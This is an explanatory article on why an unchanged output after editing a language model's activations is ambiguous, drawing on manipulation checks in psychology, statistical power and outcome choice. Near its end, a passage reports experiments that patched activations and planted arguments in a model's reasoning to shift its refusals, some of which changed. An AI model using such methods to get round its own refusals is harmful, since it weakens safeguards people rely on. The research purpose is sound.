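# When editing a model's internals changes nothing: telling a failed intervention from a failed manipulation

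## Why an unchanged output is ambiguous

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining the computation inside it. In one standard experiment, researchers suspect that a language model stores some property of its input, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, in a particular place. They change the numbers in that place while the model is running and check whether the output changes. Any deliberate change of this kind is called an *edit*. If the output changes in the expected way, this is evidence that the model uses the stored property.

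Researchers often edit a model's internals and detect no change in its behaviour. This *null result* may mean that the model doesn't use the stored property, but it may also mean that the edit didn't change the property as intended, in which case the experiment didn't test whether the model uses it. Several other things can also leave the output unchanged, and researchers can't tell these explanations apart from the output alone.

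### Inside the model

A language model splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A stack of *layers* then revises these vectors. The vector at one layer and one token position is an *activation*. The activations at one position, from the first layer to the last, make up that position's *residual stream*. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a teaching tool for non-experts, describes the residual stream as the model's running state for that token.

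Layers add to this stream; they do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer ℓ as

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

where h is the activation. Attention carries information between token positions, and in models that generate text it runs only from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, works on each position separately. Because everything is addition, whatever an early layer writes stays available further up unless something cancels it. And once attention has copied a piece of information to another position, changing the original no longer touches the copy.

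Many properties seem to correspond to directions in the space of activations. A direction is a vector v, and the dot product h·v measures how far an activation h lies along it. If singular subjects tend to give low values of h·v and plural subjects high ones, v is a candidate for the model's number direction. There is good evidence that such directions exist. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) found one in each of six language models, and flipping the activations along it reversed the models' preference between singular and plural verbs.

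After the last layer, the model compares the activation at the last position with every token in its vocabulary and gives each token a score, called its *logit*. If one token's logit is higher than another's by d, the first token is e^d times as probable.

### Three kinds of edit, and an invented example

Researchers can add a direction to an activation, which gives h′ = h + αv, with α setting the strength. They can instead take something away, which is *ablation*. To ablate a direction they subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

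h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes a cruder form of ablation, which sets a component's whole output to zero or to its average over a reference set of inputs. *Patching* replaces an activation with one from a run on different text. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", but completes it with "Paris" when the right activation is patched in from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in".

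The following example of what can go wrong uses an invented model, edit and numbers. A model is given "The key to the cabinets" and must predict the verb that comes next. The correct verb is "is", because the subject is "key". The plural "cabinets" is closer to the verb, and linguists call a noun in that position a distractor. The outcome is the logit of the correct verb, "is", minus the logit of the wrong one, "are". *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses the same measure for a simpler version of the task, which contrasts "The author" with "The authors".

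On the unedited sentence, the outcome is +4.0, which makes "is" about 55 times as probable as "are". Swapping the noun, so that the sentence begins "The keys to the cabinets", changes the outcome to −4.0, a drop of 8.0. The researchers then restore the original sentence and edit the subject's number from singular to plural at one layer and one token position. The outcome falls to +3.97, a drop of 0.03, which is less than half a percent of the drop from swapping the noun.

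The swap shows that this model's choice of verb depends on the subject's number, since changing that number in the text reverses the choice. It is still unclear whether the choice depends on the particular activation that the researchers edited, and whether their edit actually changed the number encoded there.

### Readable is not the same as used

Researchers usually choose a site to edit because a probe has succeeded there. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of an activation h, computed as w·h + b. Researchers train it on activations with known labels. If it then predicts well on new activations, the property is readable at that site. This doesn't show whether the model uses the property, which Davies and Khakzar consider perhaps the most important concern about probing.

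Suppose a probe reads grammatical number from an activation with weights w, and a later component of the model reads the same activation with weights u. Adding αv to the activation changes the probe's score by α(w·v) and the component's input by α(u·v). The probe's training chooses w to separate singular examples from plural ones, without using u. If w and u happen to be orthogonal, setting v equal to w can flip the probe's output from singular to plural without changing the component's input.

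Models sometimes contain information that can be read from their activations but does not affect the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, on trials where the model had answered wrongly, a linear probe trained on the final layer recovered the right answer 73.9 percent of the time, 37 times the rate of guessing. The model does almost no computation after its final layer, so the right answer was present but did not determine the output. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) reports that in the small model Pythia-70m, some of the features that mark plural nouns have no effect on the verb when altered.

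### Where the chain can break

Several steps separate the edit from the number in the results table. The edit changes an activation, and the researchers hope this also changes the representation of the property. Later layers compute with the changed representation, their results shift the logits, and the researchers calculate a measurement from the logits.

Solinsky and Pakhomov propose a hypothesis for the middle of the chain, using the prompt "The man I saw yesterday". The token "man" carries a mark for singular. An attention head at the last token, "yesterday", picks out "man" as the subject and copies the mark across. The head's output layer turns the mark into something like an instruction for a singular verb, which raises the logits of "is", "says" and "does". They then searched the model for features that would fit this hypothesis. When they removed plural features from plural subject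 nouns, the model produced singular verbs.

A null result means either that some step between the edit and the output failed, or that the edit had an effect and the measurement missed it. In the first case, the edit may not have changed the information it targeted. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, had this problem with BERT, an older model that fills in a masked word. They tried to change the subject's grammatical number by reflecting activations to the opposite side of a set of number directions. In layers 10 to 12 this had no effect, even when they applied it at every position. They suspected the directions, which they had fitted to activations at the subject's position, because by those layers the number information seemed to have moved to the verb's position. When they refitted the directions there, the share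 of correct verbs fell to 7.6 percent at layer 12. The first attempt alone would have suggested that BERT's upper layers do not use a linear encoding of number.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) argue that, in general, one can conclude whether a model uses a property only if one is confident that the edit made the intended change. They measure this by completeness (how fully the edit changed the target property) and selectivity (how little it changed other properties).

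Even a perfect edit can leave another copy of the information in place. Hao and Linzen compared sentences like "The author that the teachers admire is happy" with sentences like "The author that admires the teachers is happy", where "admires" also shows that the author is singular. When the subject was the only clue, editing its position alone in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. When the extra clue was present, the same edit had no effect, and neither did editing the subject and "admires" together. They concluded that BERT had spread the number over several positions. This could easily happen in the invented example. If the edit is made at "key" in a layer where attention has already copied the number to "cabinets", the model can still use that copy to choose the verb.

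Something similar seems to happen in longer texts. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting or overwriting a single step in a model's written reasoning made no meaningful difference in the great majority of cases, and attributes this to redundancy among the steps.

In *compensation*, later parts of the model make up for what the edit removed. This differs from a copy, which exists before the edit, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Davies and Khakzar point to experiments in which researchers erased a property from an early layer of BERT, and probes could often detect it again in later layers. They take this as a sign that the erasure was incomplete. The result would also fit a copy flowing in from another position, or later layers rebuilding the property from what remained.

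An unchanged output may also mean that the model does not use the representation, which is what the experiment was meant to test. This may be true only of the specific feature that was edited. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that features for "singular" controlled the verb less well than features for "plural", and they infer that Pythia-70m marks plurals and treats singular as the absence of a mark. In such a model, removing a "singular" feature from "key" might change very little, even though the verb depends heavily on number.

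Finally, the edit may have an effect that the measurement misses. Had the invented edit moved the outcome from +4.0 to +1.0, "is" would still have been 2.7 times as probable as "are". A researcher who recorded only the model's preferred verb would have seen no change, even though the edit removed three quarters of the margin. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, makes the same point about free text. Under greedy decoding, where the model always emits its most probable token, an edit that never changes the top token produces identical text and a measured effect of exactly zero. Logit differences are more sensitive, but they can also miss effects. An edit that lowers the logits of "is" and "are" by the same amount doesn't change the difference, and effects in opposite directions on different sentences can cancel in the average.

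### Failed manipulation and failed intervention

One of these explanations is a *failed manipulation*, in which the edit did not change the representation as intended. Another is a *failed intervention*, in which the edit did change the representation as intended, but behaviour stayed the same because the model does not depend on that representation. Only the second is evidence about what the model uses, since the first shows only that the edit did not work as intended.

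| Explanation of the null result | Did the edited representation change as intended? | Does the model normally use it? | Did behaviour change? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit did not take hold | No | Unknown | No | Failed manipulation |
| Another copy carried the information | Yes | Possibly | No | Neither, neatly |
| Later layers compensated | Yes | Yes | No | Neither |
| The model does not use the representation | Yes | No | No | Failed intervention |
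| The measurement missed the effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Neither |

How to classify a second copy depends on what the researchers claimed. If they claimed that the model relies on the activation at this layer and position, the result looks like a failed intervention, because the model can produce the same output without that activation. If they claimed that the model relies on the subject's number, the result is closer to a failed manipulation, because they changed one copy of that information and left the other intact. Neither label fits compensation, because the edit worked and the model does rely on the representation when it is left unedited. If the measurement missed the effect, neither the model nor the edit failed.

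An unchanged output has five possible explanations, and it is easy to settle on one too soon. For example, Lincroft and colleagues write in an introduction to patching for beginners that if the output is unchanged, the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". Barez and colleagues are more careful, warning that unchanged performance after removing a direction does not establish that the information is unused, because redundant representations or other pathways may preserve the behaviour.

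In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model steer through a small grid world and found that they could read from its activations how settled it was on its next move. They then tried to change the move by editing activations at the same site. Adding a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal size. Okcu and colleagues say explicitly that this null result does not show that the information is unused.

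Their other results support this caution. The readout predicted how settled the choice was, while the edits were meant to change which action the model chose. Editing a site that predicts the first doesn't necessarily change the second. When they replaced the entire state across a window of 12 tokens with the state from another decision, 20.8 percent of cases switched to that decision's action at the best layer they tested. So the site probably carries something relevant to the action, and the narrower edits may have missed it, which would make them failed manipulations.

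## Manipulation checks in psychology experiments

Psychologists faced this ambiguity long before anyone edited a neural network. Suppose they want to know whether anger makes people punish others more harshly. They can't set a person's anger directly, so they try to provoke it, perhaps by having an actor insult the participant, and then measure how harshly the participant punishes someone. If the insult makes no difference, anger may have no effect on punishment, or the insult may not have made anyone angry. Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018), in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?*, point out that an actor who is meant to make participants angry may make them feel contempt instead.

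Experimenters therefore measure the anger as well as the punishment. The measure of anger is called a *manipulation check*, and is often just a question asking participants how angry they feel. The social psychologist Leon Festinger recommended the practice in 1953, warning that it is "rarely safe to assume beforehand" that a manipulation will succeed.

Stanley Schachter's 1950s studies of anxiety, which Hauser and colleagues describe, show how a manipulation check can determine the interpretation of a null result. Schachter hypothesized that anxious people seek company. A stern experimenter told participants that they would receive a series of electric shocks. The participants rated their anxiety, then reported whether they wanted to wait alone or with others. In the first experiment, the threat raised anxiety. In the follow-ups, it did not raise anxiety significantly overall, and in some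 of them the randomly assigned groups did not differ significantly in their wish for company.

Without the anxiety ratings, that null result would have counted against the hypothesis. The ratings suggest instead that the manipulation failed, since the two groups had not clearly differed in anxiety. If the threat had made people much more anxious and they still hadn't wanted company, the result would have been evidence against the hypothesis.

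Fiedler, McCaughey and Prager (2021) point out in *Quo Vadis, Methodology?* that an experiment in which x did not change cannot test the hypothesis that a change in x causes a change in y. They apply this to replications, where a failure without a manipulation check may mean that the original hypothesis is wrong or that the new manipulation did not work.

### How often psychologists check

Psychologists endorse manipulation checks more often than they use them. In a survey that Hauser and colleagues cite, more than 75 percent of social psychologists called a check necessary in a well-designed laboratory experiment. Yet Hauser and colleagues found one in only 204 (33 percent) of the 614 empirical papers they collected from five journals in 2015 and early 2016. Some of the other papers may have had no manipulation to check. Fiedler and colleagues, who counted experiments separately, found some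 kind of check in 71 of 143 in the journal where Hauser and colleagues had found the highest rate. *More than meets the ITT* (Kane, 2024), a guide to null results in survey experiments, reports that well under half of published experiments in political science include a check.

Many of these checks are weak. Some test only whether participants read the instructions, but a participant can read every word of an insult without getting angry, as Fiedler and colleagues observe. Only nine of the 143 experiments had what they call a diagnostic check, which tests whether the manipulation both changed the intended state and left rival states alone. Those two requirements correspond roughly to completeness and selectivity in an edit to a neural network. VCU News reports in *An untested foundation* that psychologists Chester and Lasko examined 348 manipulations from published studies and found no evidence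 of validity for roughly 42 percent.

Reported checks also succeed suspiciously often. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (2024) pooled experiments on whether deliberate thinking changes people's moral judgments. Of the 58 effect sizes from studies with a check, 56 came with a report that the check had succeeded. The most common check compared response times, on the theory that deliberate thinkers take longer. People also slow down when they are tired or confused, so a study can easily pass this check without having changed how deliberately people think. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a study whose check failed.

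### Two objections

Asking people how angry they are can change how they react. Hauser and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants who rated their anger had different cardiovascular responses to a provocation than those who did not. In another, sorrow lowered people's life satisfaction, but not if they described their feelings first. A manipulation check that asks about feelings could therefore produce a null result by itself.

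A manipulation check may have suppressed the effect being studied in a large replication of a famous experiment on smiling. In the original, people who held a pen between their teeth, which forces a smile, rated cartoons as funnier than people who held it between their lips. The replication found no such effect, but its organisers had filmed participants to check that they were following the instructions. A later study ran the experiment with and without the camera and found the effect only without it. The difference between the two versions was not statistically significant, so psychologists still disagree about whether the camera suppressed the effect.

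Moving the check to the end of the experiment keeps it from affecting the outcome but can make its answers less accurate. Someone who has just punished an enemy may no longer feel hostile, or may infer from the punishment that they must have been angry. Researchers can instead run the experiment both with and without the check, which doubles the number of groups. Hauser and colleagues prefer a pilot study, in which separate participants undergo the manipulation and then answer the check. *Do Health Messages Come from Mars or Venus?* (2026) used five such pilot tests after preliminary trials showed that checks inside the main questionnaire were tiring participants. A pilot only shows that a manipulation works on similar people, so it may still fail in the main experiment.

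Fiedler and colleagues reply to Hauser and colleagues. They agree that a blatant question can distort an experiment, but they think researchers can always find a subtler check, or run extra groups whose outcome data they ignore. They don't demand a check when earlier work has established the manipulation. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Hauser and colleagues also approve of unobtrusive measures. They suggest, for example, a continuous recording, such as heart rate, that begins before the manipulation and runs until the end, so that nothing new happens to the participant at the moment the researchers later choose to examine.

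The other objection is that a check may measure the wrong thing. Some psychologists try to make people feel powerless by having them recall a time when they lacked control, and then ask how much control they had. *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?* (2024) notes that the answer may show only that participants correctly remembered the event, whether or not they feel powerless now.

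*On the Limitations of Manipulation Checks* (Fayant, Sigall and colleagues, 2017) argues that checks cannot rule out alternative explanations of an effect, and *Making inferential leaps* calls them "at best uninformative". Suppose a sad film also makes viewers hostile to the experimenter. Their sadness ratings rise, so the check succeeds, but the hostility causes the change in behaviour. Researchers can reduce this problem by also measuring hostility, as a diagnostic check would, but they can't measure every state a film might induce.

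The argument is weaker when researchers use a check to interpret a null result, because there is no effect to attribute to the wrong cause. The check only has to establish that the intended state changed. A poor check can still mislead. If it measures what participants remember instead of what they feel, it can indicate success when their feelings never changed, and researchers then mistake a failed manipulation for a failed intervention. A check that is too noisy can miss a manipulation that worked. Kane recommends testing whether the check correlates with other variables it should be related to before trusting it when it indicates that the manipulation failed.

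Kane also writes that a manipulation check can fail because participants had already received the treatment in ordinary life. At the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, telling people the virus was dangerous would have changed few beliefs. An edit that pushes an activation towards "singular" may likewise do very little if the subject is already singular.

### Dropping participants who fail the check

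Using a manipulation check to analyse only the participants on whom the manipulation worked can confound the result. Schachter did something similar when he regrouped participants by their own anxiety ratings. The link between anxiety and wanting company became significant, but people who report more anxiety may differ from calmer people in other ways that could make them want company.

Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019), in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*, found 59 articles and 36 dissertations in which researchers had dropped participants who failed such a check. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, examined 75 political science experiments for a wider class of errors, in which researchers select or adjust their data using something the treatment could have affected. They found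 such errors in 46.7 percent of the experiments.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, but selecting participants afterwards can undo this. Montgomery and colleagues imagine a school that randomly assigns students to a civics class to see whether it makes them more likely to vote. Researchers then compare only the students who have little interest in politics after the class. Those who took the class stayed uninterested despite it, while those who didn't take it include many whom it would have interested and who were more likely to vote anyway. The class could therefore seem to reduce voting even if it had no effect on turnout.

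Montgomery and colleagues showed participants a short biography of a state judge. For some, the biography added that Donald Trump had named her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This addition lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. But it seemed to raise support by 0.257 among participants who placed the judge's ideology close to their own, and to lower it by 0.460 among the rest. The addition had changed where participants placed her ideology, and therefore who ended up in each subset.

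Dropping participants who fail a manipulation check can bias the results even when failure rates are equal across conditions. When Aronow and colleagues repeated a survey experiment on nuclear weapons, 6.4 percent of participants failed the check in one condition and 7.5 percent in another. Those rates are statistically indistinguishable, but different kinds of people may have failed in each condition. If so, dropping them would leave groups that are no longer comparable.

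Both papers recommend keeping everyone in the analysis and comparing the groups as originally assigned, which gives the *intention-to-treat effect*. This measures the effect of attempting the manipulation, so it can be small when the manipulation often fails. Statistical methods can estimate the effect on the people the manipulation reached, but Aronow and colleagues warn that these methods assume the treatment has no effect on people who fail the check. Researchers can safely drop people who fail a check given *before* the treatment, as long as they apply their conclusions only to people who would pass it.

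### Keeping only the prompts on which a probe flipped

Researchers who edit activations can make the same mistake. For example, they might edit a model's representation of the grammatical subject's number in many sentences, find that a probe's output switches from "singular" to "plural" in only some of them, and discard the rest.

Suppose there are 200 sentences, with numbers invented for this illustration. In 100 of them the subject's number is clear to the model, and the unedited outcome, again a logit difference, is +6.0. In the other 100 it is less clear, and the outcome is +2.0. The average is +4.0. The edit flips the probe only in the unclear sentences and changes the outcome in none. If the researchers keep the flipped sentences and compare their edited average with the unedited average of all 200, then, adapting the algebra of Montgomery and colleagues,

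apparent effect = true effect on kept sentences + (unedited average of kept sentences − unedited average of all sentences) = 0 + (2.0 − 4.0) = −2.0

The edit did nothing, but it seems to have removed half the model's margin.

Unlike psychologists, researchers who work with models can run every sentence both with and without the edit. Comparing each kept sentence with its own unedited run gives the correct answer of zero, but this is only the effect on sentences that were easy to flip. Suppose the model relies on the edited activation in the clear sentences, where the edit was too weak to matter, but on another copy of the number in the unclear ones. Researchers who kept only the flipped sentences would see a successful edit with no effect and conclude that the model doesn't use the activation, which would be wrong for half of the original sentences.

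Comparing two edits is also a problem if the researchers keep a different set of sentences for each. Both edits might flip the probe in half the sentences, but in different halves.

It is safer to report the average effect over all the sentences, along with the share in which the edit flipped the probe. Researchers who want a narrower set can use the unedited runs to choose it, for example by keeping sentences whose number the probe read correctly before the edit. If the edit rarely flips the probe, they can improve the edit on one set of sentences and test it on another. Kane describes something similar in psychology. Searles and Mattes tried several ways of making people angry on one sample and used the most effective in their next study.

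### What carries over to neural networks

With models, the worry that a check will disturb the experiment largely disappears. Researchers can copy an activation during a run and apply a probe to the copy. The probe's result never enters the model, so the check doesn't change the output. Blackwell and colleagues note that in experiments on people, questions asked before a treatment can influence how participants respond to it, while answers collected afterwards may reflect the treatment. Researchers can safely measure a model beforehand, because an unedited run doesn't affect a later edited run if the model's weights and input stay the same.

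A manipulation check can still measure the wrong thing. A probe is only a proxy for the information the model uses, and an edit can change one without the other. Hauser and colleagues describe a similar problem in people, in which a participant who isn't scared rates herself as scared because she can tell the film was meant to be frightening. A probe that was also used to build the edit is especially likely to give the expected result, so researchers need a separate validation probe trained on different data. Confirming that the code altered the activation is even weaker evidence that the manipulation worked, much like confirming that a participant read the instructions.

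The check must also be distinct from the outcome, as Fiedler and colleagues require in psychology. Suppose researchers edit an early layer but place their probe at the last token in the final layer, just before the model computes its logits. If the model doesn't use the edited representation, this probe may still read "singular", because the information that determines the verb never changed. The researchers would then mistake a failed intervention for a failed manipulation.

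## Planning the outcome measure and the sample size

A manipulation check can show that an edit changed the representation, but not that the experiment would have detected a change in behaviour. That depends on what the researchers measure, the smallest effect they care about and how many prompts they use. They should decide all three before running the edit, because once they know the outcome barely changed, they can easily find a reason why a change of that size wouldn't matter.

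### Logits or text

An outcome can be continuous, like the logit difference between "is" and "are", or discrete, like the text the model writes. Greedy decoding can hide an edit's effect on text, and an experiment in *What Would Falsify It?* shows how often this happens.

Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a wrong answer. The models often adopted that answer. Eftekharizadeh then asked them to explain the answer, and edited activations that carried the expert's supposed choice to see whether the explanation depended on them. In the smallest of the three main models, the effect on the written explanation was exactly zero in 1,126 of 1,164 measurements. In the other two, it was exactly zero about 99 percent of the time.

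Data like these can produce a confidence interval from zero to zero, which looks like a perfectly precise finding of no effect. Eftekharizadeh calls this quantization. Similarly, a scale that displays only whole kilograms shows zero for a letter, however many times you weigh it.

Eftekharizadeh therefore also measured next-token probabilities at the point where the explanation begins, and allowed claims of equivalence only on that continuous measure. A result on one outcome could not make up for a failure on the other. The researcher also could not keep strengthening the edit until the text changed, since that would be a search for an effect. One deliberately large edit had already shown that editing at that site could change the text. Eftekharizadeh had registered the written explanation as the primary outcome and kept that label after discovering the problem, but drew no conclusions from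 that outcome.

A continuous measure can detect a shift in probabilities at one position, but that shift doesn't show that the model would have written anything different. Researchers making claims about what users see still need to report the generated text. If they expect a null result, they also need a continuous measure to interpret it.

Rounding can hide small effects even in a logit difference. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory by storing fewer digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so a change of 0.03 in a logit of that size can be lost. Eftekharizadeh kept the weights in bfloat16 but computed differences in a more precise format, and confirmed that replacing an activation with its own value gave an effect of exactly zero.

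Some behaviours, such as long chains of reasoning, can be measured only from generated text. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against setting the sampling temperature to zero (greedy decoding) to make this text repeatable. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions and its probability of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Temperature zero rounds each probability to 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. Miller recommends using the probabilities directly where possible, and otherwise sampling several answers per question and averaging their scores.

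The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave this choice implicit. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compared a simplified network with the original while swapping activations in both. Different measures of agreement gave similar scores when the swaps were mild. When Asiaee swapped half the units on average, counting matching predictions gave 0.674, while comparing the full probability distributions gave 0.578, and the confidence intervals did not overlap.

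### Outcomes stuck at a ceiling

An edit can't raise an outcome that is already at its maximum, and it may be unable to lower one that is far past the model's decision threshold. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a case that at first looked like a broken experiment. The edit patched in activations from a request with different moral content, and the outcome was how strongly the model leaned towards refusing. The patch moved the outcome by a consistent −0.083 in OLMo, but in Llama the changes went in both directions, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31.

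The same patch consistently changed Llama's moral judgment of the requests, so the patch worked. But Llama already refused 83 to 100 percent of the rule-breaking requests before the edit, which left the refusal measure little room to change. The changes in refusal became more erratic as the requests became more severe. The refusal measure was continuous, so choosing a continuous outcome doesn't remove the problem.

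Before committing to a larger run, Reblitz-Richardson used saved results to calculate how precise its estimates would be. The interval for the ratio of interest ran from −2.3 to 4.9, and no feasible number of prompts would have narrowed it enough.

Another of Reblitz-Richardson's cases combines a ceiling with a discrete outcome. Planting, at the start of a model's reasoning, an argument that the request was harmless changed none of seven refusals. Resampling seven zeros always gives zero, so the interval computed that way had no width. The rule of three gives a rough upper limit of 3/n on the true rate after no successes in n attempts, which is 43 percent here. In a later test with a graded series of arguments, the strongest changed six of ten refusals.

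Reblitz-Richardson recommends choosing prompts on which the outcome is near the middle of its range, such as requests the model refuses about half the time. Researchers can identify these prompts from unedited runs, so choosing them this way doesn't create the selection problem that comes from keeping only the prompts on which an edit worked.

The choice of scale also matters in the invented example. At a logit difference of +4.0, the model gives "is" 98.2 percent of the probability it divides between "is" and "are". Lowering the difference by 0.4 reduces this to 97.3 percent, a drop of less than one percentage point. The same change from a logit difference of zero would take "is" from 50 percent to 40. The effect is 0.4 on the logit scale in both cases, but a researcher who measured probabilities could easily miss it at +4.0, though it would be obvious near zero.

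### The smallest effect of interest

An experiment can show that an effect is smaller than some amount, but not that it is exactly zero. Researchers therefore have to choose that amount, called the *smallest effect of interest*, before anyone sees the data. It is the smallest change in the outcome that would matter to the claim.

One way to set the threshold for a practically zero effect is as a share of the natural effect, which is the change in the outcome when the property changes in the text itself. Eftekharizadeh treated an effect as practically zero if it was no more than 10 percent as large as the effect of actually changing the expert's answer. In the invented example, swapping "key" for "keys" lowers the outcome by 8.0 logits, and the researchers set the threshold at 5 percent of this, or 0.4 logits.

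The 5 percent threshold has no theoretical basis. If twenty sites contributed equally and their effects added up, each would contribute 5 percent, so a site contributing slightly less would count as negligible. That is reasonable for testing the claim that the model's choice of verb depends mainly on this site, but the threshold is too high to support a claim that the site contributes nothing.

The natural effect may also be an unfair standard, because changing the text changes every copy of the information, while an edit may reach only one. Researchers can instead use a *positive control*, an edit already known to change the outcome, and set the threshold at some fraction of its effect. Reblitz-Richardson scaled results in a similar way, dividing the effect of a patch restricted to a few directions by the effect of patching everything at the same place. In OLMo these were −0.028 and −0.083,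 so the restricted patch had about a third of the full effect. However, the threshold then depends on how strong the control is. A weak control makes the threshold very small and therefore hard to test against, while a strong one may make it so large that effects that matter are dismissed.

Researchers can also start from practical consequences. A drop of 0.4 logits multiplies the odds of the wrong verb by about 1.5 at any starting margin. From a margin of +4.0, it raises the chance of choosing "are" over "is" from 1.8 to 2.7 percent. That increase might matter to someone building a grammar checker, but probably not to someone asking where a model stores grammatical number. This approach best suits claims about safety or reliability, where people want to know the consequences.

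Whichever method they use, researchers should write the threshold down before seeing the results. Otherwise, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns about tests of improvements, they can redefine a win to fit the difference they observed. With null results, they may instead be tempted to choose a threshold just large enough to make the observed effect look negligible. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of AI models that grade other models' answers, treated differences below 0.02 as not practically meaningful. It set this threshold after the first results were in but disclosed this, so readers can at least give the threshold less weight.

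### Power and the minimum detectable effect

An experiment's *power* is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Its *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect it would detect with a stated probability, usually 80 percent.

Both depend on the standard error, which measures how much the average result would vary if researchers repeated the experiment on fresh prompts. In a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, a result counts as detected if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Repeated results would scatter around the true effect, and 80 percent of them would land above a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80 percent power, that point has to coincide with the detection threshold:

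minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error ≈ 2.8 × standard error

Miller rearranges the same relation to give the number of prompts. If the effect varies between independent prompts with standard deviation s, and the researchers want to detect an average effect of δ, they need

n = 2.8² × s² / δ²

Halving δ therefore quadruples the number of prompts.

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of how language models store memories, shows how calculating the minimum detectable effect helps interpret a null result. A step meant to resolve ambiguities changed the study's score by 0.009, which was not statistically significant. With 172 items, the minimum detectable effect was about 0.033, nearly four times the observed change. Detecting an effect of 0.009 would have taken 10 to 15 times as many items. The study concluded that its data fitted a small real effect at least as well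 as no effect.

Without this calculation, it is easy to mistake a small estimate for evidence of a small effect. Reblitz-Richardson's general rule is that a null result carries no weight without a minimum detectable effect. On one of the tasks in *JudgeSense*, nine of 24 estimates fell inside the range considered negligible. But 13 of the 24 came from comparisons too weak to detect an effect of the size estimated, so the study did not report that task as a null.

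It also helps to compare the minimum detectable effect with the largest possible effect. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) tested whether prompting AI traders to think strategically made market prices more accurate. In one set of markets, the typical error was 0.28 and the minimum detectable effect was 0.38, so the experiment could not reliably have detected even the complete elimination of error. In a harder set, the typical error was 0.69 and the minimum detectable effect was 0.36. The study treated only the null result from the harder set as informative.

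An effect smaller than the minimum detectable effect can still be real, and an experiment will sometimes detect it, but less than 80 percent of the time. Reblitz-Richardson also warns against comparing two effects by whether each exceeds its minimum detectable effect, because they may differ only in how precisely the researchers measured them. If one layer gives a significant effect and the next does not, the researchers still need to test the difference between the layers.

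### Comparing each prompt with itself

The invented example has so far used one sentence. The researchers now plan to test the edit on 400 prompts, and swapping the noun again lowers the outcome by 8.0 on average. They run every prompt with and without the edit and record the change. In a pilot on other prompts, these paired changes had a standard deviation of 1.2 logits. If the 400 prompts were independent, the standard error would be

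1.2 / √400 = 0.06

and the minimum detectable effect would be 0.17 logits.

Pairing each prompt's edited and unedited values greatly reduces the minimum detectable effect. Suppose the logit difference has a standard deviation of 3.0 across prompts, because some sentences are much easier than others, and the edited and unedited values are correlated at 0.92. Ignoring the pairing would give a standard error of 0.21 and a minimum detectable effect of about 0.6, too large for a threshold of 0.4. Subtracting each prompt's unedited value removes most of the variation in difficulty. Miller recommends the same method for comparing two models on the same questions, where the gain is usually smaller because the two models' scores are less closely correlated.

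### Prompts that share a template

The 400 prompts are not independent, because the researchers made them by filling each of 40 templates, such as "The ___ to the ___", with ten different sets of nouns. Prompts from one template share a structure, so an edit with an unusually large effect on one may well have a large effect on the others. Ten such prompts therefore contain less information than ten unrelated ones.

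The *design effect* is the factor by which this raises the variance of the average. With m prompts in each template and a correlation of ρ between their changes, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8

for a correlation of 0.2. (It is a coincidence that this equals the 2.8 in the power formula.) The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect, from 0.06 to 0.10, and the minimum detectable effect becomes 0.28 logits instead of 0.17. The 400 prompts carry about as much information as 143 independent ones.

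This is still below the smallest effect of interest, 0.4, so the experiment is large enough to detect an effect that matters. If it detects none, showing that the effect is below 0.4 still requires an equivalence test, which has its own power formula.

Adding prompts to existing templates would hardly improve the experiment, as the invented designs below show. They all assume the same standard deviation and the same correlation between prompts that share a template.

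| Design | Prompts | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 templates of 10 | 400 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 40 templates of 100 | 4,000 | 0.087 | 0.24 |
| 80 templates of 10 | 800 | 0.071 | 0.20 |
| 400 templates of 1 | 400 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Writing 40 more templates helps more than generating 3,600 more prompts from the old ones.

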